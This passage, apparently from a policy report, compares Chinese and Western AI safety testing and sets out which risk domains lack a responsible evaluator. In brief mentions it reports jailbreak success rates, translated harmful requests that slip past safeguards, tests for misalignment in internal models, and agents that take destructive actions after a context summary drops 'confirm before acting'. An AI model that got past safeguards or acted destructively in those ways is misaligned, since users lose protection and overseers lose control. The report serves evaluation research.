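| Mainly West | Rogue agents inside AI companies | – | METR, May 2026 |
| Mainly West | Sabotage of AI safety research | – | UK institute, September 2026 |
| Neither | Radiological and nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Neither | Emotional dependence | – | Survey only: UK institute, December 2025 |

Chinese and Western lists of severe risks are more alike than the two sides' politics would suggest. The biggest difference is in how much access evaluators get to models, and when. Western evaluators tested several models before release in 2026, some with the safeguards off. These publications don't report comparable access for any outside evaluator in China. China's leading developers often release open weights, which can't be recalled, so late testing is a more serious problem for those models than for closed ones.

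The testing in the row on rogue agents also depends on access, since METR needed companies to open their internal models to it. Chinese rules would not require this access, because they apply to services offered to the public, not to models that companies keep internal.

The table's nuclear row may omit secret Chinese and Western tests. China has more rules on emotional dependence than the West, but not necessarily more tests. It regulates human-like AI services, and TC260 has made their security a priority for new standards, so a standard test could follow.

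### Testing each other's models

The US center, which is responsible for assessing adversaries' AI, has tested several Chinese models. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the company's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the center used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives more often than the American models did. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2 independently and Kimi K3 jointly with the UK institute.

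Public weights make Chinese models easy for Western evaluators to test. They can run a model as often as they can afford to and retrain it to see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. The findings benefit users everywhere, including in China, where a developer may learn about a weakness from a foreign government before any domestic tester has published one.

Chinese evaluators test Western models too, mainly through Concordia AI's platform, but they are at a disadvantage because the strongest American models are closed. For part of 2026, the US government also barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Chinese evaluators who do get access test the product with its filters on. This shows fairly well what a user can do with the model, but it may understate what someone who stole the model could do with it. Comparisons between closed American models and open Chinese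 ones can therefore mislead in either direction, depending on whether the reader wants to know about the product or the model's underlying ability.

Chinese institutions also use Western results. The World Internet Conference relies largely on the UK institute, METR and the American developers' own documents for its account of what models can do in cyberattacks. That is sensible, since few others have had access to models such as Mythos Preview. But when Chinese and Western reports agree about the danger, they may be citing the same test results.

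Each side distrusts the other's motives. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal law on AI. Others argue that if Washington is truly worried, it should first strengthen its own rules. The US center's public reports since June 2026 have covered only Chinese models, which gives these critics another argument. A reader of those reports alone would conclude that only Chinese models have dangerous flaws.

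Western critics object that the Chinese state's idea of a safe model includes obedience to the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but argues that key parts of China's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". It adds that the Party's goals constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. A model could pass every registration test because it reliably withholds facts its users need.

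This objection is strong against content tests but much weaker against tests of hacking or biology. A simulated network, for example, is either breached or not, whoever built it. Evaluators on both sides could still withhold or publish results for political reasons, so the best protection is to release enough detail for a rival to repeat the test.

### Whether little publication means little testing

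Chinese tests are easy to undercount. In 2025 Ding, a specialist who translates Chinese AI documents every week, concluded that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed over time and dealt largely with hallucinations. Ding later found CAICT's detailed tests of 15 coding models in a longer report and corrected the mistake in 2026. A coverage table that relies on English sources will probably miss more tests than Ding did.

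A great deal of content testing in China certainly goes unpublished. Every registered service has gone through an assessment, but the public almost never sees the answers. CAICT's anonymous results also show that an institute can do far more testing than outsiders can link to particular models. Z.ai must have had some evidence about GLM-5.3's hacking skills before it delayed releasing the weights.

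There are good reasons, though, to think that Chinese evaluators do test less for severe risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who took part in the debate over China's AI rules, said in an interview summarized by Ding that the rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. Two legal scholars at Tongji University wrote in 2026 that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models, and proposed a permanent center to do so.

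Computing power also limits testing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry that is building around a shortage of it. Hacking tests need far more computing power for recent models than for older ones, so an evaluator with few chips may have to stop a test before the model reaches the limit of its abilities.

China therefore probably tests heavily but out of public view for content risks, and more lightly for severe risks, with state agencies doing some secret work that outsiders can't measure. The US center's silence could also make American government testing look as thin as China's.

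### Readiness and proposals for joint tests

The World Internet Conference's report tries to compare countries' preparations directly. Researchers from Beijing wrote it with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. The researchers looked for public evidence up to August 31, 2026 on 130 indicators in 24 countries, including China, the United States and Britain. They used these indicators to give each country one of five grades on 22 broader measures. The top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

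| Measure | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Writing and updating standards | 16 of 24 |
| Taking part in international cooperation | 14 of 24 |
| Safety research and risk modeling | 11 of 24 |
| Red-teaming and testing of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Control over how companies deploy AI | 5 of 24 |

Countries have thus found it easier to write standards than to test models. The report does not score or rank countries overall, so it does not show whether China is better prepared than Britain. It also leaves out military AI.

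A country can earn either of the top two grades for red-teaming and system tests only if its institutions have published results for whole systems or agents. A government that tested every model in secret could not earn these grades on that work alone. The report acknowledges that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is missing, but a reader who sees only the percentages could easily overlook this.

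The paper proposes that countries start by comparing methods and running joint evaluations, and accept each other's results only later, because different benchmarks and risk classifications can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It suggests common rules for test conditions and reporting results, jointly built datasets, and joint red-teaming under controlled conditions. Cooperation could begin with agents, high-risk applications, cyber and fraud-related misuse, critical systems and biosecurity. Zhou Bowen also raised mutual recognition of results at the first meeting of TC260's new working group in March 2026.

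The proposals do not specify which country would test what. They also need a forum that includes China, which is not in the International Network. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe AI. However, if this organization and the Network work separately, they could develop incompatible testing methods.

The other possible route is direct talks between the United States and China, which agreed to a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over chips and military uses makes the talks vulnerable to disputes about intent, access, verification and security. An American institute would be very unlikely to share its hardest hacking tasks, because they could help China's military as well as its evaluators.

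Testing an open-weight model would avoid much of this difficulty. Both governments could download the same version of GLM or Kimi, agree on a public set of tasks, and run them on their own machines without sharing secrets or asking a company for permission. Judging by the International Network's pilot, American and Chinese testers would probably spend their first exercise working out why their results differ.

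## Risk domains for which no evaluator takes responsibility

Chinese and Western evaluators leave some of the same risks out of their published tests. Those risks may still be covered, either by someone who is responsible for them and tests in secret or by another regulator. Two studies from 2025 measured how much evaluators publish about a wide range of risks, and later studies updated some of their findings.

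### How much developers and outsiders report on social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2025) is the largest comparison so far of what developers and outsiders report about AI's effects on society. It covers 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources. Third parties alone wrote 211 of the later sources and developers alone wrote 17. In the other 20, developers tested both their own models and other companies'.

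The study covers seven impacts: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues left out joint tests with the UK institute, METR and Apollo because those dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. They scored each source on each impact from 0 to 3:

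- 0 means the source reports no evaluation.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2 means a concrete result with little about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

The scores measure disclosure, so a badly designed test can still get a 3 if the report describes it fully.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers built the sample. They counted a developer's report whether or not it mentioned bias, for example, but found third-party studies by searching for evaluations of each impact, so those studies were almost certain to contain one.

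Developers and third parties both report most consistently on sensitive content, but third parties do the most thorough work on bias and unequal performance. Hardly anyone covers data and moderation labor, which only 8% of developers' release reports mention. Third parties can't assess it alone, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. They also lack the information to assess environmental impact, since some cloud providers won't disclose even a data center's zip code.

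A developer that tests carefully for weapons risks may still report little about social impacts. Reuel and colleagues gave Anthropic's release reports an average score of 0.51 on social impacts, compared with 1.30 for Google's and 0.74 for OpenAI's.

Developers' reporting has declined over time, most clearly on environmental impact, where the average score was 2.25 for the four models from the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 models from the third quarter of 2025. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter. Each quarter contains few models, so the recovery may not last. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

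In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and nonprofit developers. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that their company downplayed it because of the political climate. The same person said an evaluation often goes ahead only if it helps sell the product, affects business metrics or is legally required. Another said companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. But developers had published environmental figures before, so a lack of methods is unlikely to explain the decline in reporting.

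### What popular benchmarks test

*Bench-2-CoP*, from August 2025, measures coverage by counting test questions. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared popular benchmarks with 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that the European code of practice lists as possible sources of systemic risk. They worked as follows:

1. They reviewed the public documents of five large developers and chose five widely used benchmarks. They added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether it did better. The six contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from the general-knowledge test MMLU.
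2. Experts labeled a sample of 597 questions with every capability or tendency that each question tests.
3. Three AI models labeled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.
4. Gemini labeled all the questions.
5. The researchers calculated each category's share of each benchmark and averaged the six shares, so that MMLU did not dominate.

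The table shows selected results. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can test several things.

| Capability or tendency | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-term planning | 851 | 3.0% |
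| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Cyberattack skills | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN knowledge | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Processing media is the best-covered capability, but most of the questions about it only describe an image in words, so they do not test whether a model can interpret images.

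The researchers also grouped the categories under the four risks named in the code. By their count, 88.2% of all questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN weapons, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control. The figure for manipulation is misleading because it includes every question that could reveal a false or biased answer. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception.

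The zeros need similar caution. Prandi and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio, but the six benchmarks they studied did not include those tests. Their study therefore shows that general benchmarks can't replace tests of dangerous capabilities, but not that nobody runs such tests.

### Later measurements

Specialized safety benchmarks also have gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new variants of known risks, and two could reveal dangers that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 explicitly stated which risks they covered, so anyone compiling a coverage table has to guess what the others cover.

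Risk coverage looks better in benchmarks for AI agents than in the general benchmarks examined in *Bench-2-CoP*. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 agent benchmarks in May 2026. Nine dealt mainly with interactions among agents, the largest group for any risk, and six with autonomy and control, including self-replication and resistance to shutdown. The general benchmarks had few or no questions on these subjects.

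However, 34 of the 40 benchmarks run in a sandbox, and none has robustness as its main subject. Li and colleagues also found no test of what happens when an agent fills its context window and summarizes the older text. The summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". This can happen without an attacker, and it has already led real agents to take destructive actions.

Public tests now also exist for the four risks named in the European code. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026) groups 19 public benchmarks under these risks. It also shows that a different rule for combining the scores can change which model looks safest. These counts still measure only how many tests exist, and a benchmark offers no protection unless someone runs it on new models.

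### Three conditions for a gap

An untested risk is a gap in responsibility only if it meets three conditions:

1. No mandate names it. A mandate can be a law, an official code, a government's instructions to an institute or a contract with an evaluator. A developer's own policy doesn't count, because the developer can rewrite it.
2. No evaluator publishes a regular test of it, meaning one that it repeats on new models.
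3. No other regulator or professional field covers it.

Any published test from 2026 also rules out a candidate, even if nobody has promised to repeat the test. This rule will miss some gaps, but it reduces the chance of accusing evaluators of neglecting something they are working on. The table applies the conditions to the main candidates, some of which are split into narrower risks. A dash means the table has no example.

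| Candidate | Mandate that names it | Published test in 2026 | Other regulator or field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | European code; TRAINS taskforce | – | Nuclear security agencies | Not a gap |
| Harmful manipulation | European code | Anthropic; Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | Not a gap |
| Self-harm and child safety | UK institute, for child sexual abuse | Anthropic | – | Not a gap |
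| Emotional dependence | – | Related tests in ForesightSafety Bench | Chinese rules on human-like services | Not an established gap |
| Collusion and leaks among agents | – | Academic benchmarks | – | Not a gap |
| Chain reactions among agents | – | – | Financial regulators, for trading | Probable gap |
| Concentration of power | – | – | Competition and election authorities, in part | Not an established gap |
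| Models used only inside a company | Illinois law | METR | – | Not a gap |
| Languages other than English | – | Gaikwad | – | Not a gap as a whole |

Nuclear and radiological weapons don't meet the first condition, because they are named in the European code. Brundage and colleagues also list nuclear risks among the main subjects of outside assessments that use developers' non-public information. But no one regularly publishes results, so readers can't tell how well the testing is done.

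Harmful manipulation also has owners and recent tests, although the two in the table used AI models, not people, as the audience.

The effects of AI on mental health and minors include several separate risks. Anthropic tests for self-harm and child safety, but emotional dependence is harder to classify. The benchmark by Tong and colleagues has 94 categories, including psychological manipulation, flattery and psychological harm. A model could do well in all of these and a lonely user could still come to depend on it as their only company. At least one authority does handle dependence, since China regulates services that act like people.

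Evaluators also need to divide up the research on interactions among agents, which testing each agent alone would not replace. Several 2026 benchmarks test for collusion or leaks. One, AgentLeak, runs groups of agents through 1,000 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and finance. According to Li and colleagues, checking only the group's final output would miss 41.7% of the privacy violations, because the agents also leak information in messages to each other.

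But none of the 40 benchmarks tests for cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads through a system of connected agents. Some come close, such as PsySafe, which gives one agent a malicious personality and measures whether the others follow its lead. That is an attack, while a cascade could start with an honest mistake about a price or a delivery date. The European code mentions a related risk, the tendency to "mis-coordinate", but does not name cascading failures as a risk that developers must assess. Of all the candidate risks, cascading failures come closest to meeting the three conditions.

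Concentration of power is the risk that AI helps a small group gain control over a market, a company or a state. Reuel and colleagues excluded it from their study because it depends on how people deploy a model. Competition authorities, election officials and courts each deal with part of it. A tester could still check whether a model would help an official falsify an election or would secretly favor its own developer. There is too little evidence available to tell whether anyone regularly runs such tests.

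In spring 2026, the outside evaluator METR tested the most capable internal models at four companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. This access matters because testing only a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. METR's spring tests covered only misalignment, so they did not address the risk that a thief or malicious employee would misuse an internal model.

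Using a language other than English can affect any risk domain. The International Network's exercises covered many such languages, and Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Gaikwad machine-translated 100 harmful requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then dropped 25 about copyright because they measured skill more than safety. For example, the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

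The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 remaining requests in English, but it gave 35 to the 375 requests in the other five languages combined (9.3%). An AI model graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones, so the rates for single languages are uncertain. The test is also weak evidence about larger models. Languages as a whole therefore do not belong on the list of domains without a responsible evaluator, but no evaluator is clearly responsible for the narrower job of repeating weapons and cyberattack tests in other languages. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) notes that the evaluation literature overrepresents English-language work, so coverage studies may also understate testing outside English.

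### Why domains go without an evaluator

No one takes responsibility for some risks because they do not come from any one company's product. For example, an ordering agent from one developer might send a wrong figure to a pricing agent from another. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model passed its tests, but neither is responsible for testing the two agents together.

A developer can also leave a risk out of its own policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized one company for omitting loss of control and automated AI research without giving a reason, even though the company said it considered speculative risks. Outside evaluators test for both risks, so the omission does less damage than it would if only the developer could test for them. Outsiders are less likely to test for an omitted risk that is less popular, because their incentives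 draw them to popular ones.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies could help. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can identify blind spots, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The announced plan is for Accenture to test models, alignment and safeguards, which developers and others already test.

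A second obstacle is the lack of an agreed measure. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that current science does not adequately cover some severe risks. Existing tests may also disagree. Li and colleagues compared how four agent-safety benchmarks ranked 12 models and found almost no agreement (0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). The benchmarks covered three different risks, so some disagreement was likely, but a company could still choose the benchmark on which its model looks safest.

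The harms themselves are also hard to compare. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Without a principled scale of severity, a funder can't easily decide whether a new test of dependence is worth more than another test of hate speech.

The law can prevent some tests. In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to test whether a model will refuse to produce them. Secrecy laws also keep classified weapons knowledge from evaluators without security clearance. Studies with minors usually need parental consent and ethical approval, and no ethics board would let researchers try to make teenagers dependent on a chatbot. Reuel and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protection for people who report results in good faith. These could reassure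 developers or researchers who fear a lawsuit, but they would not give anyone access to classified weapons knowledge.

Secrecy can instead leave a domain with an evaluator whose work nobody else can check. In November, METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that it had left things out, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

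Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing from it. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had less to reveal. A company may want to redact more when an evaluator has seen more, and a new evaluator in the same domain may then have to start almost from nothing.

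Finally, some harms appear only after release. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tests miss risks from new uses because test conditions differ from real ones. Time is also a problem, because a study that followed users for six months would have ended long after Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1.

Gaikwad compares this to cryptography. For years, academics tested the mathematics of encryption, as they were trained to do, and their proofs were sound. But Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost all of it came from faulty installation, software and bank procedures. In the same way, an automated attacker can search a list of known harms thoroughly without revealing that the list is incomplete.

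### When a gap is sensible

Evaluators can reasonably leave a risk untested if it is small, if people can observe it better once the AI system is in use, or if another regulator already handles it. Each reason may apply to some risks but not others.

Limited public testing is easiest to justify for nuclear weapons. Building one requires uranium or plutonium, which governments guard, so a model's advice removes less of the difficulty than it might in biology. Publishing detailed test questions could also help an attacker. But this only justifies keeping the results secret, since a government could still confirm that it tests each leading model and name the agency responsible without revealing any questions.

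Assessing environmental impact and working conditions doesn't require testing the model. Existing regulators know how to inspect data centers and workplaces, and AI evaluators have no special skill in either. The difficulty is getting information from developers. They used to disclose more about energy use and then stopped, so voluntary reporting is a weak substitute for a legal duty to disclose.

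The effects on users' mental health are easier to see in real conversations than in a laboratory. Yu and colleagues show how such data can improve a test. They calculate the expected number of bad answers by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hateful content. Users asked about hateful content nearly three times as often as about self-harm, so the expected number of bad answers per million queries was about 11 for self-harm and 69 for hateful content.

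Those figures don't measure severity, so they could make self-harm look like the smaller problem. One answer that encourages a suicide is worse than many insults. The method also counts each answer separately, so it would miss a user who slowly withdraws from friends over hundreds of harmless-looking chats. It is reasonable not to require a six-month study before every release, but much harder to justify having nobody follow users afterward. Developers hold most of the data needed to do this, so an outside researcher would need access to it, with protection for users' privacy.

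Who should test for concentration of power depends on what the test would measure. Judging whether a company has too much control over a market is a job for competition authorities, and an AI institute would add little. Testing whether a model will help someone rig an election means examining the model's behavior, which election officials are poorly equipped to do. An AI evaluator could add this to its existing misuse tests with little extra work.

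Leaving languages untested is hard to defend on any of the three grounds. Gaikwad's whole test took about two hours on an ordinary computer. Developers do fix some of these problems after release. In 2023 other researchers broke GPT-4's safeguards in 79% of attempts with translated requests, compared with 9.3% in Gaikwad's test, although the models and methods differ. But developers can fix only the problems they hear about, and databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so a Yoruba speaker who gets dangerous advice is less likely to appear in them.

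Chain reactions among AI agents are the hardest gap to excuse. Nobody has measured the risk, so we don't know whether it is small. Waiting to observe it in use is a poor plan, because an error could spread through many companies' systems before a person noticed. Financial regulators have experience with trading programs that react to each other, but they have no authority outside financial markets. Evaluators could start with a small test, connecting agents from several developers in a simulated supply chain, inserting one wrong figure, and counting how many agents act on it.
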